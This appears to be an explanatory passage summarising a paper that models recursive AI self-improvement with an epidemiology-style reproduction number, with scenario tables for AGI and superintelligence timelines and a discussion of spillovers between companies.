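*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, from September 2026, has no random arrivals and doesn't keep the returns ratio constant. It measures capability on a logarithmic scale, by how much AI has cut the cost of a fixed set of research tasks. Its reproduction number determines whether a small gain leads to larger gains in later rounds of AI development:

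reproduction number = χa/σ

Here a is the boost to research from a small gain in capability, χ is the share of that boost that survives testing and deployment, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. The name comes from epidemiology, where an outbreak grows if each case causes more than one new case.

If χ, a and σ are constant, this model has the same equation as Li and colleagues' delayed model, with χa in place of λ and σ in place of β. The reproduction number is then r. The paper also finds the same limit on speed, which is that a small gain can't grow at a rate above the logarithm of the reproduction number, divided by the delay, however much effort goes into research.

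The two models differ in how difficulty changes. In *Recursive Criticality*, σ rises without bound as capability nears a limit set by the current approach to AI, so the reproduction number must eventually fall below 1 and any period of self-amplifying progress ends. The paper illustrates this with five scenarios that differ only in a. In all five, AGI lies halfway to the limit, superintelligence lies 80% of the way, and the delay is six months. The peak reproduction numbers below follow from the paper's formula.

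| Scenario | Peak reproduction number | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.18 | 21.3 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Weak amplification | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

Feedback brings forward the date of superintelligence much more than the date of AGI. Even in the smooth scaling scenario, where gains never amplify themselves, superintelligence arrives 22 years sooner than it would without feedback. In the weak scenario, gains stop amplifying themselves well before AGI, but the progress made by then still brings both dates forward. In the rapid scenario, gains are still amplifying themselves when AI passes both thresholds.

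These dates aren't forecasts either. The 24-year baseline comes from an expert survey with a median AGI date of 2050, and the values of a were chosen to produce different kinds of behaviour, since nobody has measured them. A new approach to AI could also raise the limit and start another period of amplification, so progress might come in several bursts.

One company's progress can be misleading in this model because improvements also spread between companies. In one scenario, three companies each have a reproduction number below 1, but they share enough advances that the group's number is above 1. The wait between AGI and superintelligence is then 2.8 years, even though each company puts in less effort than in the weak scenario. A forecaster who estimated r separately for each company would wrongly conclude that amplification was impossible.

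Rising difficulty also changes which outcomes a forecast must assign probabilities to. Capability in this model never becomes infinite, but it eventually crosses every threshold below the limit but none above it. If the limit is fixed but unknown, the chance of never crossing a given threshold is the chance that the limit is at or below it. Estimates of r near today's capability provide little information about that chance, because difficulty rises most steeply near the limit.
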